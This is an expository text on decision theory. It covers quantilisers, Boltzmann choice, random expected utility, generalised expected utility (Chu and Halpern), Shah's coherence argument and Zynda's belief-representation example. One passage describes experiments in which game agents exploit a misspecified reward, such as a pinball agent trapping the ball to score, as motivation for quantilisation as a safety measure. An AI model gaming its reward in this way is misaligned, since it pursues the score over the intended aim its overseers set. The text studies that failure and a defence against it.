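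No ranking fits these choices. If the menu contains only A and C, and the default is again uniform, each option has a cap of 100% and the agent always takes C. A is therefore acceptable on the menu of four but not on the menu of two, which violates α. The choices differ because the cap changes between the menus. An agent free to choose any probabilities would take C both times.

#### The reason for the cap

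The cap protects against costs that the utility function leaves out. Suppose each option has a hidden cost c(x), which is never negative. Because P(x) is at most D(x)/q,

Σ P(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x) × c(x)

A quantiliser that draws from the top 10% has an expected hidden cost at most ten times that of the default, whatever the costs are. No looser constraint would guarantee this, because if the agent chose some option more than ten times as often as the default does, all the hidden cost might lie in that option.

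The same cap, which a threshold lacks, answers the objection about building a maximiser. If the default comes from human behaviour and people would hand over a decision of this kind once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 10% does so at most once in 1,000 times, however high the expected utility of handing over.

The protection weakens when the agent makes many choices. If it quantilises each of six independent decisions with q = 10%, it may be up to a million times as likely as the default to follow a particular sequence of six actions. MIRI says that ordinary quantilisers also handle some other cases badly, including those where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

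Whether a cap is the right constraint depends on what the utility function leaves out. Carey compared quantilising with maximising and with imitating the default. If the hidden part of an agent's performance can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, some quantiliser has the best guaranteed performance. If it can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee than quantilising. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitating has any guarantee. The online essay *when to use quantilization* argues that a weighted sum of expected utility and closeness to the default cannot replace the cap, because an agent that maximises such a sum tends to settle on a single action, which may do unlimited hidden harm.

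Carey also ran experiments on three computer games in which the agents' reward differed from the real aim. In one, a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilisers did better at the real aim than trained maximisers in all three games. A quantiliser with q = 1% also did much better than plain imitation in a game about hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

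### Boltzmann choice

A quantiliser on the four options never takes D. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, takes every option some of the time. It chooses option x with probability

P(x) = exp(EU(x)/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(EU/T) over the whole menu, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Each extra T of expected utility multiplies an option's chances by e, or about 2.7.

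| Temperature | A (EU 4) | B (EU 4) | C (EU 7) | D (EU 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.4% | 19.6% |

At low positive temperatures T, the agent is close to a maximiser, and at high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly at random. If T is negative and near 0, it almost always takes the worst option. Adding a constant to all the utilities has no effect, but doubling them is equivalent to halving T.

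Conditions α and β don't help here. Every option is acceptable on every menu, so both conditions hold, and the ranking that fits is a tie among all options. A tie doesn't reflect that at T = 1 the agent takes C about 150 times as often as D. A theory of rules like this one has to explain the choice probabilities themselves.

#### Expected utility plus entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is H(P) = −Σ P(x) × ln P(x), which is 0 when the agent is certain to take one option and ln 4, or about 1.39, when it chooses evenly among four. An agent that maximises

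F(P) = Σ P(x) × EU(x) + T × H(P)

follows the Boltzmann rule exactly.

To prove this, let P* stand for the Boltzmann probabilities. By definition, ln P*(x) = EU(x)/T − ln Z, so EU(x) = T × ln P*(x) + T × ln Z. Substituting this into F gives

F(P) = T × ln Z − T × Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/P*(x))

The last sum is the relative entropy of P with respect to P*. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. So F is highest when P = P*, where it equals T × ln Z.

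At T = 1, taking C for certain gives F = 7 + 0 = 7, and choosing uniformly gives F = 4.25 + 1.39 = 5.64. The Boltzmann probabilities have an expected utility of 6.70 and an entropy of 0.40, so F = 7.10. Compared with taking C for certain, the agent gives up 0.30 in expected utility and gains 0.40 in entropy.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain why an agent might care about entropy. Their agent starts from a default distribution, and departing from it has a cost because finding a good option takes time, energy or computation. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable events. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions. Singling out one of four equally likely options has a cost of T × ln 4, the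 same as halving the possibilities twice.

In general, their agent maximises expected utility minus T times the relative entropy of its choice distribution with respect to the default distribution D. It therefore chooses x with probability proportional to D(x) × exp(EU(x)/T). When the default is uniform on a fixed menu, the objective differs from F only by a constant.

Boltzmann choice and quantilising both keep an agent near a default, but they limit different things. With T at about 2.65, a Boltzmann agent has an expected utility of 5.5 on the four options, the same as the quantiliser with q = 0.5. The Boltzmann agent takes C 56% of the time, more than twice the default probability, while the quantiliser takes it exactly twice as often as the default. But the Boltzmann agent's choices are more spread out, and it takes D 8% of the time. For that expected utility, the quantiliser has the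 lowest possible cap on the ratio of any option's probability to its default probability, and the Boltzmann agent has the highest possible entropy.

Ortega and Braun also consider an old puzzle about limited agents. An agent with too little time to find the best option presumably also has too little time to find the best trade-off between utility and effort. They answer that the agent need not solve that harder problem. It can draw options at random, keep the best one so far, and stop when its resources run out, while an observer describes the result as a trade-off. They treat the number of draws as the counterpart of 1/T, and prove that the gap between the two kinds of distribution shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows.

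The proof has little bearing on agents that make only a few draws, because with many draws both distributions concentrate on the best option. An agent that takes the best of two draws chooses C 1.75 times as often as A, and A four times as often as D. A Boltzmann agent would need a temperature of about 5.4 to match the first ratio and about 1.4 to match the second. If the expected utility of C rose from 7 to 9, a Boltzmann agent would choose C more often, but the agent with two draws would behave as before, since it uses only the order of the expected utilities.

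#### Expected utility plus noise

The Boltzmann rule also describes an agent that tries to maximise expected utility but makes mistakes. Suppose the agent adds an independent random error to the expected utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. The economist Daniel McFadden showed that this produces Boltzmann probabilities if the errors follow an extreme value distribution, in which the chance that an error is at most t is exp(−e^(−t/T)).

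The proof turns the comparison into a race. For each option, let S = exp(−(EU + error)/T), so that the option with the highest total has the lowest S. The chance that S is greater than s works out as

exp(−s × e^(EU/T))

This is also the chance of waiting longer than s for an alarm that goes off at random, at a constant average rate of e^(EU/T). The agent therefore chooses the option whose alarm goes off first. At T = 1, the alarms for A, B, C and D have rates of 54.6, 54.6, 1,096.6 and 7.4. Each alarm's probability of going off first is its share of the total rate, which is the Boltzmann probability of its option. Errors with a different distribution, such as the normal, would give different probabilities.

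So an agent that deliberately randomises and an agent that makes errors when comparing options can have the same choice probabilities on every menu, and we cannot tell them apart from their choices alone. The Boltzmann rule is also a case of Luce's rule, with e^(EU/T) as an option's weight, so the example of the buses and the train counts against it too.

### A maximiser drawn at random

In McFadden's derivation, the agent always takes the option with the highest score, and only the scores are random. Even so, the hypothesis that an agent is a Boltzmann agent differs from the hypothesis that it maximises expected utility with a utility function that varies from one occasion to the next, and the two have different consequences.

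Suppose an agent draws a utility function at random each time it faces a menu, and then maximises its expectation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, proved that choice probabilities can arise in this way, with ties having no chance of occurring, if and only if they satisfy a continuity condition and three others:

- Monotonicity: adding options to a menu never raises the probability that the agent chooses one that was already there.
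- Extremeness: the agent never chooses an option that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- Linearity: if every option is mixed with the same lottery in the same proportions, the choice probabilities stay the same.

Extremeness holds because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the lotteries it combines, so the mixture can be best only if it ties with them. Linearity is the independence axiom applied to each of the utility functions.

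For example, suppose the worst and best outcomes always have utilities of 0 and 10, and the utility of the middle outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. C always has an expected utility of 7, and A has the utility of the middle outcome. The agent therefore chooses A 30% of the time and C 70%. It never chooses B or D, because C offers a better chance of the best outcome than either. Mixing every option equally with the worst outcome halves all the expected utilities but leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

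A Boltzmann agent satisfies monotonicity, since adding an option only increases Z. It violates extremeness because it chooses B 4.5% of the time at T = 1, even though B is a mixture of 40% C and 60% D and no expected utility function can rank it strictly above both. It also violates linearity, because mixing every option equally with the worst outcome changes the choice probabilities. The expected utilities become 2, 2, 3.5 and 1, which halves the gaps between them and lowers the probability of C from 90% to 65%.

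Both failures arise because McFadden's derivation gives each option its own error, so B's error can be high while those of C and D are low. If the errors were in the utilities of the outcomes instead, B's score would always lie between those of C and D. A population of expected utility maximisers therefore could not produce Boltzmann probabilities on all menus, however varied their tastes were.

A quantiliser with a uniform default and q = 0.5 keeps the same choice probabilities when every option is mixed with the worst outcome, because the mixing leaves the options' order unchanged. But it violates extremeness, because it chooses B 25% of the time. It also violates monotonicity, because it never chooses A from a menu of A and C but chooses A 25% of the time when B and D are added.

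### Constraints and added terms

None of these agents maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense, except at extreme settings. Two of them do something closely related.

| Rule | Does a ranking of the options fit? | Relation to expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any EU of at least 3 | yes, one with two levels | not maximised |
| Accept anything within 1 of the best | no, because indifference is not transitive | not maximised |
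| Take the second best | no | not maximised |
| Quantilise with q = 0.5 | no | maximised under a cap on each probability |
| Boltzmann choice with T = 1 | only a tie among all options | maximised with T times entropy added |

The quantiliser maximises expected utility, as a maximiser does, but over a smaller set of permitted choices. Its cap depends only on the default, so it is the same for every utility function. For the agent with a fixed threshold, expected utility is part of the constraint. Picking evenly among A, B and C is the most spread-out choice that avoids every option worth less than 3, and this description gives no reason to favour C over A.

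Adding entropy changes the agent's goal. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them. A Boltzmann agent with T = 1 values the coin toss at 4 + ln 2, or 4.69, and either option alone at 4, so it strictly prefers to toss the coin. It can also score two courses of action differently when both produce the same probabilities over outcomes. Taking B gives it a 40% chance of the best outcome and a score of 4, while choosing between C and D itself, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, gives it the same chance but a score of 4.67. No utility function defined on the outcomes can rank one course above the other, because both lead to the same lottery.

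With a uniform default, the quantiliser acts as a maximiser on this menu when q is 25% or less, because the top group then contains only C. A Boltzmann agent has a nonzero probability of choosing D at every positive temperature, but at T = 0.5 that probability is below 1 in 20,000.

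## Definitions of expected utility broad enough to cover every rule

Up to now, an agent has counted as an expected utility maximiser only if the expectation of some utility function ranks the options as the agent does. This excludes maximin agents, agents that aim for a middling expected utility, and agents that rank options by whether they clear a threshold. Two looser definitions would include them. The first allows beliefs that are not probabilities and operations other than multiplication and addition, without changing the outcomes. The second describes the outcomes in more detail and keeps the usual arithmetic, so that, for example, a prize won by gambling is a different outcome from the same prize won by playing safe.

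### Replacing the arithmetic

Calculating the expected utility of an act requires a probability for each event, a numerical utility for each outcome, multiplication and addition. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern (2003) replace all four with more general counterparts and call the result generalised expected utility (GEU).

A plausibility measure, Pl, takes the place of probability. It assigns each event a value from some ordered set, with the lowest value ⊥ for the impossible event and the highest value ⊤ for the certain one. The only other requirement is that an event be at least as plausible as any event it contains. The values can be words like "unlikely" and "likely", and some of them may not be comparable with each other.

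Utilities can also be words, such as "bad" and "good". A relation specifies which utilities are at least as good as which others, but it need not be complete or transitive.

The operation ⊗ combines a plausibility with a utility, and ⊕ combines the results. The order in which ⊕ combines things must make no difference, and a utility that is certain must keep its value, so ⊤ ⊗ x = x. The results can belong to a new set with its own relation, as long as this agrees with the relation on utilities. The GEU of an act f is then

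GEU(f) = ⊕ Pl(f yields utility x) ⊗ x

where ⊕ runs over all the utilities x that the act might yield. With probabilities, real numbers, multiplication and addition, this is ordinary expected utility.

The formula also covers agents who consider more than one probability for an event. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that all 60 are black or that all 60 are yellow. The plausibility of an event is then a pair of probabilities, one for each hypothesis, and ⊗ and ⊕ multiply and add within each hypothesis. If winning has a utility of 10 and losing 0, a bet on red has a GEU of (3.3, 3.3) and a bet on black has a GEU of (6.7, 0).

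The agent still needs a way to compare pairs. If it ranks one pair above another only when its expected utility is higher under both hypotheses, it cannot compare these two bets. If it compares pairs by their lower number, it prefers to bet on red. The second method, maxmin expected utility, ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across the probability measures the agent considers possible.

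### Any preferences at all

Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts has a generalized expected utility (GEU) representation, even if the preferences are incomplete or cyclic.

The proof treats each outcome as its own utility and each event as its own plausibility. The operation ⊗ pairs every state in an event with an outcome, and ⊕ joins the lists of pairs together. For a stroll without an umbrella, this gives

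{dry} ⊗ comfortable ⊕ {rain} ⊗ wet = {(dry, comfortable), (rain, wet)}

The right-hand side is a complete description of the act, so every act is its own GEU. The relation on GEUs can then be the agent's preference relation.

Unlike Savage's theorem, which extracts a unique probability function from an agent's preferences, this proof extracts nothing from them. Even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates has this representation as well as the usual one. Chu and Halpern also prove a version closer to Savage's, in which all agents facing a given set of acts share the same plausibility measure, operations and relation on GEUs, and differ only in their utility functions. But in that proof, each outcome's utility carries a label that specifies the agent's entire preference relation.

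Every preference relation still has a GEU representation even under some natural restrictions, such as the requirement that if x is at least as good as y, then x ⊕ z is at least as good as y ⊕ z. In the construction, adding a term to the description of one act never produces the description of a different act, so this requirement never applies to two acts that the agent has to compare.

The theorem's one limit is that it does not cover an agent who prefers one of two acts that have the same outcome as each other in every state. Suppose Alice owns a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry. In every state, carrying the red umbrella has the same outcome as carrying the blue one, so both acts have the same GEU whatever the operations are. If Alice prefers the red one, her preferences have no GEU representation unless the outcomes include the colour of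 the umbrella.

### Representing a rule

A representation of a single ranking can use any utilities and beliefs that produce that ranking. In the second part of their work, Chu and Halpern require a representation of a decision rule to keep the agent's tastes and beliefs unchanged. For every decision problem that the rule covers, GEU must give the same ranking as the rule, using the same acts, outcomes and utility function, and the same plausibility measure if the rule uses one. The operations and the relation on GEUs are unrestricted and can change from one problem to the next.

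A rule has such a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Uniformity: the rule treats two acts alike if they give each utility the same plausibility. If the rule does not use beliefs, it need only treat two acts alike when they have the same utility in every state.
- Respect for utility: if each of two acts has a constant utility across all states, the rule ranks the acts in the order of those utilities.

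Both conditions are necessary. An act's GEU depends only on the plausibility of each utility it could yield, and an act certain to yield utility x has a GEU of ⊤ ⊗ x, which is x.

To show that these conditions are sufficient, Chu and Halpern adapt their earlier construction. For a rule that uses beliefs, ⊗ now pairs a plausibility with a utility, so the GEU of an act is a list of its possible utilities and their plausibilities. The relation on these lists copies the rule's ranking of acts. Uniformity guarantees that the rule treats acts with the same list alike, and respect for utility keeps the copied relation consistent with the one on utilities.

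#### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin does not depend on beliefs, so its representation can use any plausibility measure. Chu and Halpern assign plausibility 0 to the impossible event and 1 to every other event. They define 1 ⊗ x as x, and x ⊕ y as the lower of x and y. The GEU of an act is then its worst possible utility.

Minimax regret is another rule that does without beliefs. An act's regret in a given state is the gap between its utility and the best utility available in that state, and the rule prefers acts whose greatest regret is small. Suppose someone is deciding how to spend a day that may turn out rainy or dry:

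| Act | Utility if it rains | Utility if dry | Greatest regret without the museum | Greatest regret with the museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Go hiking | 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Visit the museum | 9 | 3 | – | 7 |

If the museum is closed, maximin selects staying at home, because its worst utility is 4 and hiking's is 0. Minimax regret selects hiking, because staying at home on a dry day gives 6 less utility than the best alternative, while hiking in the rain gives 4 less.

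For the GEU representation of minimax regret, ⊕ again returns the lower of two values, and p ⊗ x is x − ln p. The plausibility of an event is e^(m − M), where m is the highest utility that any available act yields in any state of the event, and M is the highest in any state. With the museum closed, m is 4 for rain and M is 10, so rain has a plausibility of e^(−6). Hiking's values are 0 + 6 = 6 for rain and 10 for dry weather, so its GEU is 6. Staying at home is certain to yield 4, so its GEU is 4. An act's GEU always equals M minus its greatest regret, so GEU and minimax regret give the same ranking.

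These plausibilities do not measure how likely rain is. When the museum opens, the plausibility of rain rises from about 0.0025 to e^(−1), or about 0.37, because the agent can now get a utility of 9 in the rain. Staying at home also becomes better than hiking, although neither act has changed. The theorem allows this because minimax regret takes no beliefs as input, so the representation can use any plausibility measure that produces the right ranking.

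#### Choquet expected utility

Some rules use beliefs that do not add up as probabilities do. Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, starts from a function ν that assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. Larger events never get smaller numbers, but the number for two separate events together need not be the sum of their numbers. If an act's possible utilities are u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, its value is

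u₁ + Σ ν(the act yields at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. The agent counts the lowest utility in full and then adds each further step, weighted by its belief that it will get at least that far. If ν is a probability function, the result is ordinary expected utility.

Chu and Halpern show with three states that this rule is not uniform. The agent is sure that the true state is either s₁ or s₂, but has no evidence about which. Its belief in an event is therefore 1 if the event includes both s₁ and s₂, and 0 otherwise. It compares two acts:

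| Act | Utility in s₁ | Utility in s₂ | Utility in s₃ | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| g | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

Each act yields each utility in exactly one state, and the agent's belief in any single state is 0. So the acts give each utility the same plausibility, and a uniform rule would have to treat the acts alike. But the Choquet rule ranks g above f, because g yields at least 2 in both s₁ and s₂, while f yields only 1 in s₁. This could not happen with probabilities, since the probabilities of s₁ and s₂ would determine the probability of getting one or the other.

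This example is better evidence against uniformity than against the Choquet rule, because the agent has a good reason to prefer g, which is certain to yield at least 2. Chu and Halpern themselves find uniformity less compelling when the plausibility of single utilities does not determine the plausibility of a range of utilities.

#### Keeping only the order of tastes and beliefs

Replacing the agent's belief function with the set of all probability measures that divide probability between s₁ and s₂ recovers its ranking of f and g. The lowest expected utility is 1 for f and 2 for g, the same as their Choquet values, and maxmin expected utility does have a GEU representation. But s₁ and s₂, which were equally plausible under the original beliefs, are now incomparable, because some of the measures favour s₁ and others favour s₂.

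Chu and Halpern therefore define a weaker notion, an ordinal representation, which can change the utilities and plausibilities as long as it preserves the order of each. A rule has an ordinal GEU representation if and only if it ranks sure outcomes in the order of their utilities. The condition is so weak because the proof can label each utility with its outcome and each plausibility with its event, then ignore the labels when ordering them. With these labels, the GEU of an act again describes the act completely, so the relation on GEUs can match any ranking that the rule returns.

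The labels also have to distinguish values that rank equally in the order. An ordinary plausibility measure does not allow this, so for this theorem Chu and Halpern relax the definition to let two different values be equally plausible.

In *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule*, Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot (2024) instead extend the formula to represent Choquet expected utility. They build on mass functions, which assign weight to sets of states as well as to single states. In the three-state example, all the weight is on the set {s₁, s₂}. For beliefs of this kind, the Choquet value of an act is the sum of each set's weight times the act's worst utility in that set. That gives 1 × min(1, 2) = 1 for f and 1 × min(3, 2) = 2 for g, as before. Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot define a general algebraic version of mass functions and a corresponding utility, XEU, and prove that a rule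 needs to meet only a very weak condition to have an XEU representation.

### What GEU makes of EU-determined rules

Chu and Halpern's results carry over from acts to lotteries. They cover rules that transform the given probabilities, such as rank-dependent utility, but they do not cover most rules based on expected utility. Rules based on expected utility are all uniform, because the probabilities of the different utilities determine a lottery's expected utility, but most of them do not respect utility.

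In the running example, the worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 10. A minimiser ranks the sure worst outcome above the sure best. An agent that aims for 5 ranks those two equally, and an agent with a threshold of 3 ranks the sure middle and sure best outcomes equally. As rules, minimising, aiming for a target and using a threshold therefore have no GEU representation. They have no ordinal representation either, because all these comparisons are between sure outcomes.

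The same argument applies to any rule that ranks options by g(EU), with the same function g in every decision problem. For any numbers a > b, some decision problem has one outcome with utility a and another with utility b. To respect utility, the rule must rank the first outcome above the second, so g(a) > g(b). Therefore g is strictly increasing, and the rule gives the same rankings as ordinary maximisation. Although GEU includes maximin and minimax regret, it adds no new rules of this form.

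A rule can avoid this result by using a different g for different sets of possible outcomes. Suppose it caps expected utility halfway between the utilities of the two best possible outcomes. With utilities of 0, 4 and 10, the cap is 7. The sure outcomes score 0, 4 and 7, so the rule ranks them in the right order and has a GEU representation. It still isn't expected utility maximisation, because it ranks option C equal to getting the best outcome for certain, as the rule with a cap of 6 did.

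Each individual ranking these rules produce has a GEU representation, which can be simple. For the agent that aims for 5, one can keep the probabilities, the three utilities, multiplication and addition, and change only the relation, so that one number is "at least as good" as another when it is at least as close to 5. This meets every requirement of GEU, and the same method works for any EU-determined preference ordering. But the resulting representation does not represent the rule, because it changes the agent's tastes. The rule's input ranks a utility of 10 above a utility of 4, and the new relation reverses that order.

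These theorems do not cover quantilising or Boltzmann choice, because a decision rule in Chu and Halpern's sense returns a preference relation, while these two return choice probabilities.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Alice's preference for the red umbrella had a GEU representation once the outcomes included its colour. If the outcomes include enough detail, ordinary expected utility is sufficient, without changing the arithmetic.

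Suppose an agent chooses between B and C on Monday and between B and D on Tuesday, and each choice reflects a strict preference. Of the three, C has the highest chance of the best outcome and D the lowest. There are four ways to choose:

| Monday: B or C | Tuesday: B or D | Utilities that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | best above worst |
| B | D | worst above best |
| B | B | none |
| C | D | none |

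The agent that aims for an expected utility of 5 takes B on both days, so it is not an expected utility maximiser if the outcomes are just the prizes. But suppose an outcome is a whole history, including the agent's actions, and the utility of a history is the number of days on which the agent took B. Taking B twice then has a utility of 2 whatever prizes the agent wins, and every other course of action has a utility of 1 or 0, so the agent maximises expected utility. The same is true in each of the other three rows if the utility of a history is the number of days on which the agent acts as it actually does.

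Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in general form in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). His utility function assigns 1 to each action that the agent's policy would take, given the history so far, and 0 to any other action. The agent's own policy gets 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. The robot maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

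The argument does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Shah points out that the axioms about lotteries do not apply if one observes only which history an agent brings about, without any probabilities. The remaining axioms require only that the agent's preferences over histories be complete and transitive, and an observer can always construct such preferences by ranking the chosen history first. Shah adds that the theorem constrains behaviour more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment, but that there is no reason to assume an AI system would care only about snapshots.

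An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin each time is a partial exception. The expected utility of a mixture is never higher than that of its best component, so no utility function makes tossing the coin strictly better than both actions. The agent can count as a maximiser only if the two actions have equal expected utility.

#### Which distinctions can matter

Redescribing outcomes is sometimes reasonable. Someone who takes the sure $2,400 in Allais's first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in his second might explain that winning nothing is worse after turning down a sure $2,400. If winning nothing ordinarily has a utility of 0, and $2,400 and $2,500 have utilities of 0.96 and 1, then winning nothing after turning down the sure $2,400 might have a utility of −1. A single utility function then fits both preferences. In the first choice, the sure amount has an expected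 utility of 0.96 and the gamble has 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.96 − 0.01, or about 0.954. In the second, the 33% chance of $2,500 has an expected utility of 0.33 and the 34% chance of $2,400 has about 0.326.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked where this should stop. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly and staying at home after turning down Rome is not, so they are different outcomes. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences don't form a cycle.

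If Maurice can always make this reply, transitivity rules nothing out, because splitting an outcome in two removes any apparent cycle. Broome answers by distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them, and they count as the same outcome. Susan Hurley had similarly argued in *Natural Reasons* (1989) that requirements of consistency have no content unless there are substantive limits on what a person's preferences can be about.

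Under Broome's principle, the best outcome after choosing B and the same outcome after choosing C count as one outcome unless there is a reason to prefer the first. If they count as one, the agent that takes B on both days no longer maximises expected utility. In Allais's case, winning nothing in one choice counts as a different outcome from winning nothing in the other only if disappointment or regret is a good reason to treat it as worse.

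The principle requires a view about which preferences are rational before one can apply the axioms, but many decision theorists hope to judge preferences only by their consistency with each other. They could instead let the agent decide, and distinguish two outcomes whenever the agent is not indifferent between them. But Maurice will never have to choose between staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome, since no menu offers both. Broome calls a preference between two such outcomes nonpractical. An observer who relies on Maurice's choices therefore cannot tell whether he really distinguishes the two outcomes or only says so to escape the cycle.

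Fine-grained descriptions of outcomes also cause trouble for the representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern require preferences over every lottery on the set of outcomes. If one outcome is staying at home after turning down the mountains, some of these lotteries might yield that outcome when the mountains were never offered. Savage already assumed preferences over acts that nobody could carry out, but these lotteries are contradictory. Shah's utility function can reproduce an agent's actual choices without any such preferences, but then the axioms are not used to derive it.

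### What each definition excludes

The loss of predictive power under the wider definitions is clearer when there are more options. Ten lotteries that differ only in their chance of the best outcome can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways. An expected utility maximiser can have only two of these rankings, from the highest chance to the lowest or the reverse, so an observer who sees one strict preference can predict the other 44 comparisons. If any GEU representation is allowed, or if the outcomes can include the agent's own choices, all 3,628,800 rankings are possible and the observer can predict none of the 44.

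Calling an agent a maximiser in either of these senses therefore doesn't help predict what it will do next. Restricting the definitions can make some predictions possible. With Broome's principle, those predictions depend on which distinctions are reasonable, and with GEU they depend on which operations and relations one allows.

Chu and Halpern accept that GEU without restrictions gives no guidance, and call this "a feature, not a bug", because they want a common framework for studying decision rules. A representation can also be much shorter than a list of preferences. For maximin, it only has to specify that ⊕ returns the lower value and that every possible event has full plausibility. The representation that works for every agent is no shorter than such a list, since its relation on GEUs copies the agent's preferences.

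This framework lets us compare rules by the restrictions they satisfy. Chu and Halpern match each of Savage's first six postulates with a condition on GEU, so we can adopt or drop each one separately. The sure-thing principle, for example, corresponds to a cancellation condition. If we split each act's GEU into a part x from some event and a part y from the remaining states, then x₁ ⊕ y₁ must compare with x₂ ⊕ y₁ exactly as x₁ ⊕ y₂ compares with x₂ ⊕ y₂. Matching postulates with conditions in this way requires that the parts of an act's GEU combine to give the whole, as they do for all the rules below.

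| Rule | What ⊕ does | How the agent compares results | Complete? | Cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | adds | by size | yes | yes |
| Maximin | takes the lower value | by size | yes | no |
| Agreement of two hypotheses | adds within each | both must agree | no | yes |
| Maxmin expected utility | adds within each | by the lower number | yes | no |

Addition satisfies cancellation because one can subtract the shared part from both sides, but taking the minimum does not. If two acts yield 3 and 5 when it rains, and both yield 2 when it is dry, maximin ranks them equally because each has a minimum of 2. If both instead yield 10 when it is dry, maximin ranks the second higher because its minimum is 5 and the first's is 3.

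In Ellsberg's urn, the agent that follows maxmin expected utility prefers a bet on red, worth (3.3, 3.3), to a bet on black, worth (6.7, 0). If both bets also pay out on yellow, each gains (0, 6.7). Red or yellow is then worth (3.3, 10) and black or yellow is worth (6.7, 6.7), so the agent now prefers black or yellow. An agent that ranks two bets only when their order is the same under both hypotheses never reverses a preference in this way, but it cannot compare the bets in either pair. Both agents use the same beliefs, utilities and operations, and differ only in how they compare the results.

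A designer can also start from properties that a rule ought to have. *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (2012) gives axioms for a narrower class, algebraic expected utility, which includes ordinary expected utility and allows other measures of uncertainty. Rules in this class keep a form of linearity and are dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent has no reason to abandon its plan merely because time has passed. They can therefore handle Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. For software agents, Chu and Halpern suggest choosing the operations to fit the available information, such as a set of probability measures or a user's verbal ratings, and then adding whichever of Savage's conditions the designer wants the agent to satisfy.

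## The same preferences from different beliefs and a different formula

Generalised expected utility changes the arithmetic so that more agents count as maximisers. Even preferences that already fit ordinary expected utility may fit another formula equally well if the agent is assigned different degrees of belief. It is then unclear which degrees of belief the agent has.

### Leonard and Maurice

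The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, imagined two agents, Leonard and Maurice. Leonard's degrees of belief are probabilities, and he ranks acts by their expected utility. Maurice, who is not the traveller in Broome's example, gives each event a "believability" of

b = 9p + 1

where p is Leonard's probability for the event. His scale runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. He ranks acts by adding up b × u − u over the events that determine the outcome.

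Suppose a fair die decides which of the outcomes with utilities 0, 4 and 10 the two men get.

| Act | Leonard's expected utility | Maurice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best if even, worst if odd | ½ × 10 = 5 | 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45 |
| Best on a six, middle otherwise | ⅙ × 10 + ⅚ × 4 = 5 | (2.5 × 10 − 10) + (8.5 × 4 − 4) = 45 |
| Middle whatever happens | 4 | 10 × 4 − 4 = 36 |

Maurice's score for every act is nine times Leonard's, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. The two men therefore have the same preferences, including the tie between the first two acts.

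Maurice's believabilities are not just probabilities multiplied by a constant, because they don't add up as probabilities do. He believes to degree 2.5 that the die will show a five and to degree 2.5 that it will show a six, but he believes to degree 4, not 5, that it will show one or the other. Dividing his believabilities by 10 doesn't turn them into probabilities, because each of the six faces would then get 0.25, for a total of 1.5.

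Maurice subtracts u because of this failure to add up. Without the subtraction, his score for the second act would be 25 + 34 = 59 if he treated "not a six" as one event, and 25 + 50 = 75 if he counted the other five faces separately. With the subtraction, the score is 45 either way.

### From preferences to probabilities

Probabilism is the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Many philosophers have argued for it from representation theorems. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, sets out the argument with three premises:

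- Preference Consistency: a rational agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms.
- Representation Theorem: if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they maximise expected utility relative to some utility function and a unique probability function.
- Representation Accuracy: if an agent's preferences can be represented in this way, those utilities and probabilities are the agent's actual utilities and degrees of belief.

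It follows that a rational agent's degrees of belief are probabilities.

Critics of expected utility theory usually attack the axioms, as Allais did, but Zynda's example threatens Representation Accuracy instead. Maurice has the same preferences as Leonard, so he satisfies the same axioms, and the theorem assigns both men the same probabilities. If Maurice's believabilities are a different state of mind from Leonard's probabilities, the probabilities assigned to Maurice do not accurately describe what he believes.

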